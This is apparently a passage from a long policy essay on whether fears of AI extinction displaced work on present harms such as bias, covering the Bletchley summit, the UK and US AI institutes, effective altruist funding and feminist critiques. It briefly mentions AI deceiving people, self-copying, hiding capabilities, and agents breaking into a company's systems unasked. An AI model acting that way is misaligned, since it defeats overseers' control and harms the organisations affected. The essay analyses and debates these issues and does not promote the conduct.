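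Critics of the summit objected both to its subject and to its guest list. The objection to the guest list would stand even if Sunak had picked the right subject, because a trade union has as much interest as a software company in whether people lose control of AI. The government had met some civil-society groups and arranged four public events beforehand, but three of the hosts were research bodies and the fourth, techUK, represents the technology industry. The TUC's Kate Bell said that the future of AI shouldn't be left to "tech bros and politicians". The government later described the discussion as "broad and inclusive" in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

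The signatories also claimed that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is partly plausible. A regulator who inspects lending software gets practice in demanding records from companies and punishing those that refuse, but doesn't learn how to tell whether a powerful model is hiding what it can do.

Rudra (2023), in *Why are men so scared of robots?*, explains the agenda in terms of gender. She thinks men such as Sunak and Elon Musk, whom Sunak interviewed on the summit's last evening, like to imagine themselves as superheroes saving humanity. In her view, this fantasy distracts from automation and from biased software that affects who gets a job or goes to jail. Her evidence includes Sunak's lightsaber collection and Musk's ten seconds in *Iron Man 2*. Like Chowdhury's complaint about the people who fear extinction, this may explain the subject's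 appeal without showing that the danger is unreal.

### Harris asks for whom a harm is existential

Kamala Harris, then Vice President of the United States, spoke at the American embassy in London on the day the summit opened (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She began with the usual meaning of "existential" but did not mention loss of control. She said people call AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons existential threats because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity".

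She then described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Finally, she asked whether a flood of false information isn't existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities.

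Harris's argument starts from the premise that extinction is so bad because its victims lose everything. Some people lose nearly everything to existing AI systems. If total loss is the reason governments should prevent extinction, they have the same kind of reason to protect those people. Whittaker had made a similar point against Hinton six months earlier, but Harris turned it into a proposal about what government bodies should do.

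Kamala Harris's wider use of "existential" makes it harder to treat everything short of extinction as a minor problem. A man who dies because his insurer cut him off has lost his life. It matters a great deal that other people survive, but that doesn't make his loss smaller. The wider meaning also gives an institute for "AI safety" a reason to examine an insurer's software, which it would not have if safety meant only the survival of the species.

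The wider use of "existential" doesn't distinguish harms by how many people they affect or whether anyone can put them right. A court can free the young father, though it can't give him back his time in prison. After extinction, nobody would be left to put anything right. If a harm is existential whenever it ruins one person's life, then cancer, house fires and road accidents are existential too. Suppose an official could either test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons or inspect an insurer's algorithm, but has the resources for only one. Calling both dangers existential wouldn't help the official choose.

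Democracy differs from the other examples because Harris's question covers both a permanent loss of democracy everywhere and a single corrupted election. On Bostrom's definition, the permanent loss could well count as an existential catastrophe, but the corrupted election would not.

The threatened woman is entitled to police help whatever anyone calls her situation. The word "existential" is useful mainly for getting her case into a discussion that others have already limited to existential threats.

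Harris said "We must manage all these dangers" and did not ask anyone to stop working on extinction risk. In the same speech she announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would set standards for testing AI models. Her statement left open what to do when there isn't enough money or time for everything, a question both countries' institutes soon had to face.

### Bias in and out of the British institute

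Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute that week. The UK government, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of all human control over AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for its first tests:

- capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse;
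- effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, damage to privacy and loss of trust in institutions;
- the security of AI systems and their safeguards;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or making copies of themselves.

Officials had left bias to other forums when planning the summit, but they gave their new institute some responsibility for it. In an early progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. The institute was created because of fears about losing control of AI, but its early plans also covered societal harms such as bias.

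On 14 February 2025, Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would focus on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

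Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He said that the work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that his department dealt with these elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Kyle's wording is defensible, since bias had been one item under one of the four headings. But in 2023 the institute planned to test for it, and in 2025 the government ruled it out as a focus. How much work stopped is harder to judge. If the institute had barely started on bias, ministers were mostly cancelling plans rather than existing work.

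By 2026, the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It gives cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research areas. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six kinds of risk, including criminal misuse and dangerous scientific work. Bias does not appear in either list.

Other social concerns have gained ground since the renaming. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* listed four priorities for its new "societal resilience" team: excessive reliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team also planned to watch AI's effects on jobs, public information, schools, hospitals and justice. The institute's June 2026 job notice, *Research Engineer*, describes a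 Societal Impacts team that studies crime and the loss of trust in information. That spring, the institute's researchers published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

Most of this falls under the social and epistemic concerns that people feared a focus on extinction would push aside. Discrimination could still come up in the work on justice or jobs, but the institute no longer names it as a priority.

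### What happened in Washington

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other outside partners. In March 2025, Wired reported that the agency had sent these partners a revised agreement. In the earlier version, the agency asked them for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". In the new one, it left out all three and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin.

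The American instructions still mentioned bias, but the word's meaning had changed. Fairness researchers usually study whether software treats people worse because of their race, sex or another characteristic. The Trump administration was worried about chatbots expressing left-wing opinions, a worry that Allaham and colleagues also found in much right-wing news coverage of AI.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

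### Did extinction risk displace the work on bias?

Concern about frontier AI clearly limited the agenda at Bletchley, since the organisers said so. The case that the same concern explains the changes of 2025 is much weaker.

There is some evidence that the reprioritisation argument influenced the British institute's priorities. The February 2025 announcement contrasted bias with "the most serious risks", and the reprioritisation argument also depends on ranking problems by severity. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come "from the models themselves". The institute has since put considerable effort into addressing that danger. In February 2026, it announced 60 grants for alignment research, from a fund that it and its partners had increased to £27 million.

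But the government's announcement on 14 February did not mention loss of control. The government created only one new team, for criminal misuse, and one of its first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are a present harm. The change therefore moved the institute's emphasis partly from one group of present harms to another, and a fear of extinction can't explain that shift.

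National security explains more of the change than warnings about extinction do. The institute's new partners were the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Home Office and the cyber-security agency. Critics also saw the change this way. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports their worry that ministers were "pivoting away from ‘safety’ towards ‘national security’", and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treats the new partnerships as a turn towards defence. Neither source attributes the change to warnings about extinction.

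Growth was also part of the official case. Ministers said that confidence in AI would speed up its use and "put more money in people's pockets". On the same day, they announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services. Meyer (2025) reported the agreement alongside the change of remit in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*. The growth argument helps explain why ministers wanted a friendlier relationship with AI companies, but not why they singled out bias, since a bank or hospital might trust AI more if somebody had checked it for discrimination.

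Hostility to diversity policies is the explanation that best fits the American record. The revised agreement removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness". If officials had cut fairness to make room for work on preventing human extinction, they probably would not have cut safety too. The Action Plan then identified diversity policy as something to remove.

For Britain, the evidence of such hostility is circumstantial. On 11 February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, the American Vice President, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that American AI would be free of ideological bias. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's statement on inclusive AI. Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Vance attacked European limits on free speech and Kyle announced the institute's new name. A promise to stay out of "bias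 or freedom of speech" would have sounded reassuring in Washington. But a British minister might have wanted to keep a technical institute out of arguments about speech anyway, and the government gave crime, security and growth as its reasons.

British ministers most likely abandoned the plan to test advanced models for discrimination because of a mixture of security and economic growth concerns, with American politics affecting at least the wording of the change. Fear of extinction may have contributed earlier, by establishing in 2023 that bias was for others to handle. But without that fear, Britain might never have set up the institute, and the plan would not have existed.

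### Summits and laws with room for both

Later summits had wider agendas than Bletchley. In Seoul in May 2024, governments made innovation and inclusion priorities alongside safety, and 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The word "safety" then disappeared from the events' names, which became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

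The Indian organisers set up seven working groups for the New Delhi summit, including one on safe and trusted AI and others on social inclusion, skills and work, and poorer countries' access to computing power and data. Just before the summit, an international network of government AI institutes published its points of agreement on testing advanced models. Both kinds of concern had a place, but the balance had reversed since Bletchley, where harms to society had one of the four discussions of risk. People who fear extinction could now also reasonably have complained of distraction.

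In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator because of severe risks to human rights. A law that broad could cover both unfair lending algorithms and the testing of the most powerful models, so legislators would not have to choose between them. But the committee can only make recommendations, and the government's update on its AI plans, published a week earlier, listed no bill on frontier AI.

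## The shift towards AI among effective altruists, and the case for other causes

Effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good, have mainly supported health in poor countries, farm animal welfare, and work to prevent global catastrophes, including those AI might cause. They therefore accept the last premise of the reprioritisation argument, and some control enough money to act on its conclusion.

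### A careers adviser narrows its work

80,000 Hours, which advises people who want careers that do a lot of good, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while also covering other causes. In March 2025, it announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its new effort into helping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrive safely. It thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that few people were working on the risks, and that the technology would be harder to influence once laws and norms had settled.

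80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI, and admitted that those fields would be more neglected as a result. Staff now judge new work by how much it would help AI go well, so an article on AI and biological weapons can still qualify. They had too little time to cover everything, and writing about another cause would take time away from writing about AI. Adding that cause's vacancies to the online job board takes very little time, but 80,000 Hours later reported spending somewhat less time on vacancies in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and said it might miss jobs at less established organisations.

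The change affects a lot of people. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59 per cent said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other factor. By early 2026 the organisation had 50 staff and was preparing a new career guide. According to its *Half-year update*, the guide has a chapter on why AI is "the most pressing issue facing society".

80,000 Hours thinks that AI outweighs other causes and that most of the best careers now involve it. But it doesn't call other careers pointless or think that everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. It describes its decision to prioritise AI as a bet that might not pay off.

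One critic complained that 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done". Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that every organisation has to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but people went to 80,000 Hours partly for help choosing between such goals. The organisation promised to look for signs that its strategy was going wrong, but had not yet said what those signs would be.

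### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the movement's largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024, including efforts to bring new people into the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

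Coefficient Giving has also greatly increased its spending on health. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Its largest grant of any kind, which it announced in 2026 and made jointly with GiveWell, is $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

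*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates how effective altruist organisations divided their money in 2025. Moore works at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Moore's percentages are rough, and the "catastrophic risks" category includes pandemics as well as AI.

| Whose money | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate |
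|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole movement | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Coefficient Giving | 35% | 50% | 10% | not given |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving | 70% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Catastrophic risks received about 20 per cent of $1.2 billion in giving in 2024 ($240 million) and about 30 per cent of $2 billion in 2025 ($600 million). Nearly all of the increase came from Coefficient Giving. Other funders nearly doubled their total giving, but the share they gave to catastrophic risks fell from 20 to 10 per cent, so the amount stayed at roughly $100 million. The shift in funding towards AI was therefore mainly one funder's decision, though some smaller funders concentrate on AI even more. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, one person's classification of grants, puts AI's share at 86 per cent of the roughly $34 million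 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025.

These figures don't show that money has moved from malaria to AI. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that nearly all its funds have larger budgets in 2026, although some choices between causes are still zero-sum. There is little sign of an earlier shift either. One reader of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that between 2022 and 2024 giving fell by 9 per cent for global health and by 13 per cent for long-term and existential risks.

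Both causes could grow because total funding grew, and some of that growth may come from AI. Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025 that Good Ventures' assets had risen by about half since the end of 2023. It also expects large gifts from new donors, and Moore gives the example of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who took the 10 per cent pledge as a student. The AI boom may therefore pay for many bed nets. But Coefficient Giving warns in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that the expected money depends on the price of "some extremely volatile assets", and that very little of it may arrive.

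A growing total can still be badly divided. In a forum post, Dalva called the $1 billion for GiveWell a bad decision, arguing that money for AI, biosecurity or American democracy would probably do more good over ten years. Someone replied that Coefficient Giving has far more than this to give away, so the commitment may not have taken any money from its AI work. Coefficient Giving says that staff time, rather than money, is the main limit on its AI and biosecurity grants, which supports the reply.

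More money also changes what each extra dollar achieves. Coefficient Giving used to fund health projects that saved a year of healthy life for about $50, and it now funds projects that do so for $100. It tries to move money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each, but there is no similar cost figure for a grant to prevent extinction.

All this is evidence about poverty and disease. It is much weaker evidence about racial discrimination, violence against women or the quality of public debate, which have no categories of their own in Moore's estimates. If effective altruists gave very little to women's refuges to begin with, they can hardly have moved much money from refuges to AI.

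### Would AI solve the other problems anyway?

Some effective altruists also think that AI undercuts other causes. Rethink Priorities' researchers had heard people at a conference doubt whether their own projects were still worth doing, because they expected very powerful AI within a few years (known in the movement as having "short timelines"). The organisation's 2025 essay on other causes answers those doubts in detail.

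The hopeful version of undercutting holds that aligned superintelligence will eradicate malaria and end factory farming, so people are wasting their time on work that AI will soon do better. Rethink Priorities replies that even if this happened in five years, the progress made before then would be worth having. It adds that the argument would make AI safety work pointless too, because AI could solve that problem as well. This second reply does not account for the hopeful version's assumption that somebody has already made the AI safe.

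Rethink Priorities' better point is that problems often remain unsolved for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. A new medicine has to work outside the laboratory, and then somebody has to manufacture it, pay for it and get it to patients. A government may have to change a law, and people may have to change their habits. Rethink Priorities expects AI to be best at invention and quite good at making things cheaper, but is much less sure that it will bring about good political or cultural change. The more of these steps a project needs, the less likely AI is to complete it alone.

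Inventing a treatment does not ensure that patients receive it. Scientists have developed very effective HIV treatments, but political changes in the United States removed much of the money and organisation that got them to patients. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that this political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030, though the figure probably covers all the American aid cuts, not just those affecting HIV. A superintelligence that invented a better daily pill would not have helped people whose clinic had closed. A cheap, permanent cure would do more, but somebody would still have to deliver it. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell reports that about $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 went to urgent needs left by aid cuts, including HIV treatment and family planning.

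The researchers also ask whether anybody will use AI to make a problem worse. Nobody profits from malaria, but meat companies will use AI to defend factory farming and make it more efficient. Governments can use AI to help citizens deliberate or to control them. Human work helps decide which side wins such conflicts.

Violence against women is hard for AI to solve on both counts. NOVAH, a charity that effective altruists helped start in 2024, broadcasts a radio drama in Rwanda to prevent violence between partners, and is testing the second season in a trial with 2,400 couples. AI could help write the scripts, but the drama succeeds only if couples behave differently. Stopping a man who is already violent may also require a police officer who believes his wife. A violent man can also use AI to track or threaten her.

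An aligned AI would not necessarily solve other problems. Rethink Priorities points out that most people now accept factory farming, so an AI that served their existing preferences might expand it. Similarly, an AI that faithfully served a government with no interest in women's rights would not advance them.

This defence of other causes has limits. Rethink Priorities first argued that cheap laboratory-grown meat would take years to replace farmed meat because companies would have to build the factories. A reader replied that AI could design better factories and that rich investors could build many at once. The team agreed that construction was a weak obstacle and argued instead that customs and laws would slow the change. It also accepts that a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to change people's politics. Few people would feel safe with such a machine, but it might well solve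 some persistent problems.

### If AI kills everyone or makes plans obsolete

On the grim version of undercutting, nothing else matters because misaligned AI will kill everyone. Rethink Priorities compares this with worldwide nuclear war, which would also make most of today's work pointless, yet hardly anyone thinks people should work only on preventing one. Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons over a century at one in 1,000, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. That difference may justify spending much more on reducing AI risk, but other work still matters in the futures that escape catastrophe.

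The grim version also assumes that everyone dies. If AI instead helped a dictatorship last for centuries, people would still suffer under it, and earlier work to protect democracy could be worth more than it is now.

Supporters of the planning version would save their resources until it is clearer how AI will change the world. This makes sense for some work. A study of how a poor country should organise its clinics may be useless if AI transforms medicine next year, but very useful if that takes 20 years. But an organisation that stops work loses staff and knowledge it would need later. Rethink Priorities adds that research on AI itself can become obsolete, so the argument for waiting on other causes may also apply to AI.

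How much of a project's value survives depends largely on when it does its good. Take an invented example. A programme produces 100 units of benefit a year for 20 years, AI transforms the world after year 5, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the programme still matters after that:

- The first five years produce 5 × 100 = 500 units.
- The next 15 years produce 15 × 100 × 0.6 = 900 units in expectation.
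- The programme is therefore worth 1,400 units out of a possible 2,000.

The remaining 40 per cent can cover all three versions of undercutting. Even if the programme were certain to stop mattering after year 5, it would keep 500 units, a quarter of its value. With a 60 per cent chance that it continues to matter, it keeps 70 per cent. If it was originally worth twice as much as the best AI project, it is now worth 1.4 times as much, and a donor should still choose it. The donor should switch if it was originally worth only 1.2 times as much, because that falls to 0.84 times.

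A bed net's three years of protection all come before the change in year 5, but most of the benefit comes after it, because the child the net saves should live much longer. Suppose the child would live for another 60 years, but there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone after five. The expected benefit is then 5 + (0.9 × 55) = 54.5 years, about 9 per cent less than without that risk, so the net is still well worth buying. If AI instead cures the diseases of old age, saving the child now could add more than the 60 years assumed here.

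### The bottleneck

All three versions depend on the bottleneck argument, and Rethink Priorities objects to each of its premises. The first premise is that other causes have no significant effect of their own on the future. This makes most sense if advanced AI arrives as one event that ends in either paradise or extinction, but Rethink Priorities thinks it will more likely be many changes, in different places and over a long period. It points out that in 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected nuclear weapons to lead, by the end of the century, to the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter. One failed prediction about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, which could do much of the world's work as well as destroy things, but it does show that a very intelligent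 person can be confident about a bottleneck that never appears.

The second premise, that the only useful thing is then to make the AI transition go well, leaves out any good that people can do before the transition. That good came to 500 units in the invented example, and it is all that matters to a woman who needs somewhere to sleep tonight. Rethink Priorities makes a similar point when it defends five years of ordinary progress.

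The third premise, that only direct work on AI can make the transition go well, faces two objections. The first is that direct work might fail or do harm. Worry about AI risk has already led people to found and fund AI companies, which may have brought dangerous systems closer. The second is that work on other causes might help with AI, as in the earlier example of preparing for pandemics. Rethink Priorities claims only that pandemic work contributes to making AI safe, not that it is the best way to do so. This answers someone who thinks all other work is useless, but it won't persuade a donor looking for the most useful work.

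### Keeping its value and still losing

The strongest reply to Rethink Priorities is the reader's comment mentioned earlier, that other work can keep all its value and still be less valuable than work on AI.

One of the researchers answered that the question of undercutting would be unimportant only if other projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", and doubted that this was generally true. The reader replied that AI obviously undercuts some projects, but that the important claim was that it nearly always outweighs the rest, and that nothing in the essay counted against this claim. The researcher then suggested two kinds of exception. Some projects on climate change or factory farming might do enormous good and involve work that AI is unlikely to do. Others become more valuable because of AI, such as a campaign to ban a cruel farming technology that AI would make possible.

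These exceptions are plausible, but the researchers didn't estimate the value of any of them or compare it with the value of AI work. They say comparing whole causes was too big a task for the essay. They show that a donor shouldn't dismiss a malaria charity merely because powerful AI is coming, but they leave open whether the same money would do more good at an AI safety organisation. That depends on how much the money would lower the risk, as in the earlier example of a $1 billion grant.

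Another reader worried that someone who has spent ten years on one cause might use the essay to ask whether AI has made their work useless, find good reasons to say no, and carry on with a few adjustments. The reader thought this person should ask whether they could be doing something much better. The team agreed this was a danger. The same could happen to someone who has spent ten years on AI safety.

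### Giving sooner because AI is near

Short timelines can also lead people to give more to the poor. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a biologist who had pledged to give to charity considered how superintelligence would affect donations in 2040. If it went horribly, the biologist wouldn't be alive to help anyone, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would need much help. Both possibilities seemed to the biologist to be reasons to give generously to global health now.

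Caleb Maresca replied that there are outcomes between these extremes. AI might take most people's jobs while making investments more valuable, so a donor who had saved could help billions of people without work. Tristan Cook thought money was more likely to stop being useful, because humanity would be extinct or powerless, or society would be too strange for savings to matter. Cook therefore favoured giving faster.

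Jackson Wagner had earlier written that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to expect world-changing AI and respond by spending everything on quick help for people now, without trying to influence the change. Wagner later explained that the remark was aimed at enormous donors and that giving to good health charities is admirable. Wagner also suggested projects between the two causes, such as speeding up clinical trials so that medicines discovered with AI reach patients sooner, including those in poor countries.

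The biologist reasoned about when to give and didn't compare health with AI safety. The biologist mentioned lacking the technical skills for AI safety work, which is a good reason not to take a job in it but a weaker reason not to fund people who have those skills.

The reasoning also favours some social causes over others. A refuge or a course of pain relief helps at once, whereas a girl's education brings its benefits over decades, during which AI may change its value. Following the argument strictly would mean moving money from schools and legal reform to shelter and medicine. If AI developed more slowly than expected, people would regret neglecting the schools.

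This kind of argument was a secondary reason for Coefficient Giving to spend more on health in 2026. Its main reason was that it expected other donors to provide much more later. But it also thought that safe, advanced AI could make the world so much richer that people would need less help in future, so a fixed health budget would do more good if spent early. Its expectation that advanced AI will arrive sooner has therefore contributed to faster spending on both AI safety and health.

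### Saviour or threat

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, rejects both the hope that AI will solve every problem and the fear that makes every other problem look small. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp argue that people who hold either view treat AGI as inevitable. The public then debates how to align it, when, they argue, citizens should first ask what kinds of AI they want, who should build them and under what restrictions.

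Müller and Spielkamp give energy as an example of misplaced hope. If AI will soon help to develop fusion power, the electricity that data centres use today can seem like a temporary problem. They ask what happens if fusion comes too late, or if it provides clean electricity while data centres go on using scarce water. As with HIV treatment, a promised invention can become a reason to put off political decisions that people could make now.

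Müller and Spielkamp quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two writers on the long-term future, who describe relying on an aligned superintelligence to solve our other problems as a "tempting plan" that makes sense in many cases. But Müller and Spielkamp go on to quote their warning that some challenges will arise before superintelligence can help. The charge that people treat AGI as inevitable also applies to some of them more than others. 80,000 Hours calls AGI by 2030 "far from guaranteed", and the politicians who want to ban superintelligence must think that people can stop it.

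Müller and Spielkamp also object that calculations like Bostrom's multiply guesses by enormous numbers and leave out dignity and rights because nobody can count them. They conclude that anyone who reasons this way cannot treat present harms as comparably important. Coefficient Giving's budget counts against that conclusion, since it is giving $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in the same year that it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety. However, it divides its money partly by keeping separate budgets for different moral outlooks, so no single calculation decides how all of it is spent. Müller and Spielkamp could therefore be right that the calculation makes present harms seem less important, even if people who use it still fund work on those harms.

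AlgorithmWatch's work includes a method for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights, tests of chatbots' safeguards against false information before elections in Germany and Switzerland, and investigations into the conditions of workers who train AI. Like bed nets, these projects can help people whether or not superintelligence arrives, but they lack an estimate of cost per life saved based on many high-quality trials. A funder who chooses between causes by measured cost-effectiveness may therefore pass over them even when they do a lot of good.

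## Women's claims under nuclear and AI threats: Greenham Common and sexual deepfakes

In 1983, a group of British feminists objected to the argument that the threat of nuclear war should change people's priorities. Thousands of women were protesting against American missiles at Greenham Common, an air base in Berkshire, and the group thought fear of nuclear war was drawing women away from the fight against their own oppression. Feminist writers now make similar complaints about fear of AI. Their clearest example is the sexual deepfake, a realistic AI-made sexual image of a real person.

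### The camp at Greenham Common

The United States planned to station 96 cruise missiles at RAF Greenham Common. In August 1981, about fifty people set out from Cardiff to walk the 180 kilometres to the base. According to Physics Today's *Voices from a feminist antinuclear encampment* (2024), four women chained themselves to the fence on 5 September and demanded a televised debate with the Ministry of Defence. Some of the marchers stayed, and in February 1982 they decided to make the camp women-only. In December of that year, 30,000 women surrounded the base and hung decorations on the fence.

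*Widening the web* (McDonald, 2017) traces the movement's quarrels as well as its successes. Ann Pettitt, who helped organise the march to Greenham Common, thought nuclear weapons especially concerned women, because men made nearly all the decisions about war while civilians, mostly women and children, suffered the results. But she was wary of the women's movement, and at first men could take part. Many of the early protesters spoke as mothers and grandmothers. Eunice Stellard, a Welsh grandmother, took her grandson's sunhat when she went to chain herself to the base.

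On 10 April 1983, some radical feminists held a workshop in London whose title ended "How Dare You Presume I Went to Greenham". Their papers came out as a pamphlet, Whisker's *Breaching the Peace* (1983). In it, Frankie Green wrote that a protest isn't feminist merely because women are doing it; it also needs feminist analysis and aims. Lynn Alderson disliked the baby clothes on the Greenham fence. To her, the campers sounded like the poor woman left at home, who can only plead with the powerful on other people's behalf.

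"Is Greenham Feminist?", by Bellos, Berry and others, was the essay closest to today's dispute about AI. They wrote that between 1914 and the Second World War many militant feminists had turned to the "greater threat" of war, some as pacifists and some as supporters of the fighting. In the 1920s, other women moved from feminist campaigns to "human" ones because they thought new laws had achieved feminism's goals. Bellos and her co-authors feared that this was happening again.

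The historical argument made by critics of Greenham Common is weaker than their concern about the camp. It attributes feminism's decline to both war and success without separating their effects. British women also won the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, in the middle of the supposed decline. A better test would have been whether refuges and rape crisis centres were losing volunteers to the peace camp.

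### The campers' answers

The campers and their supporters replied that militarism and male violence had common roots. Barbara Harford and Sarah Hopkins, who both protested at Greenham, wrote that cruise missiles had become a symbol of nuclear terror, male domination and imperialist exploitation. Connie Mansueto, a member of another women-only anti-nuclear group, called atom bombs "an expression of male violence". Verso's *Beyond Essentialism* quotes a feminist handbook that blamed violence and exploitation on a dominating "male" force in everybody.

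Even if missiles and wife-beating have the same cause, a woman can work against it at a refuge as well as at an air base. Success against one also needn't reduce the other. Men went on beating their partners after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap missiles of this kind and the last of them left Greenham in 1991.

Jean Freer, who had moved to the camp in March 1982, rejected what she saw as the critics' isolationism in *Raging Womyn* (1984). McDonald quotes her claim that more women passed through Greenham than through any women's centre she had known, and that they gained a strength there which the centres often lacked. Freer also thought the camp was doing more for lesbian liberation than anything else she knew of. The sociologist Sasha Roseneil's study of 35 Greenham activists provides a little evidence for this. Of those who joined in 1981, 10 per cent identified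 as lesbian, compared with 67 per cent of those who joined in 1983.

For women like Freer, opposing the missiles was part of their liberation. This was possible because women ran the protest and lived together during it. But a woman who left a refuge to do technical work on AI safety would be unlikely to get the same benefit.

The quarrel was over an argument that recurs with AI, that a threat to everyone, such as nuclear war, should come before male violence, which threatens only some people. This leaves out who else is available to do the work. Everyone has a reason to prevent nuclear war, so a campaign against it can recruit from the whole population, whereas few people besides feminists were willing to run refuges. If twenty women had left a refuge to protest at the base, they would have added very little to a crowd of 30,000, but the refuge might have closed. Women would have gone on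 suffering the violence, with fewer people working to stop it.

### Feminist criticism of extinction talk

In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, DAME's *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI* contrasted the letter with what was happening to pregnant women. The US Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion, the previous summer. The essay describes abortion bans, the criminalisation of pregnancy and rising maternal mortality, and calls it remarkable that "tech barons" were so anxious about "jumped-up chatbots" at such a time. It concludes that "We have humanized computers and dehumanized people".

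A six-month pause in training large models would not have taken staff or money away from maternity care. The essay is stronger when it complains about whose danger counts as an emergency. A woman whose doctors delay treatment because they fear prosecution could die this week, and no open letter from the technology industry called for a moratorium to protect her. But the essay does not answer people who think the danger from AI is real. It calls ChatGPT powerful autocorrect software and says real AI won't exist for a long time, if ever. That dismissal is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into a company's systems without anyone asking them to.

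*Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence* (Kielos-Marçal, 2024) treats existential anxiety about AI as a symptom, and its subheading calls that anxiety "just patriarchy's fear of itself". Kielos-Marçal starts from science fiction, which she thinks has shaped ideas about AI more than ideas about any other technology, and asks whose plots these are. In a passage that the blogger Anders Thoresson (2024) quotes, she compares deadly AI with the monsters of earlier societies, which reveal what those societies were really anxious about. She also complains that people treat technology as an unstoppable force that they can only predict or adapt to.

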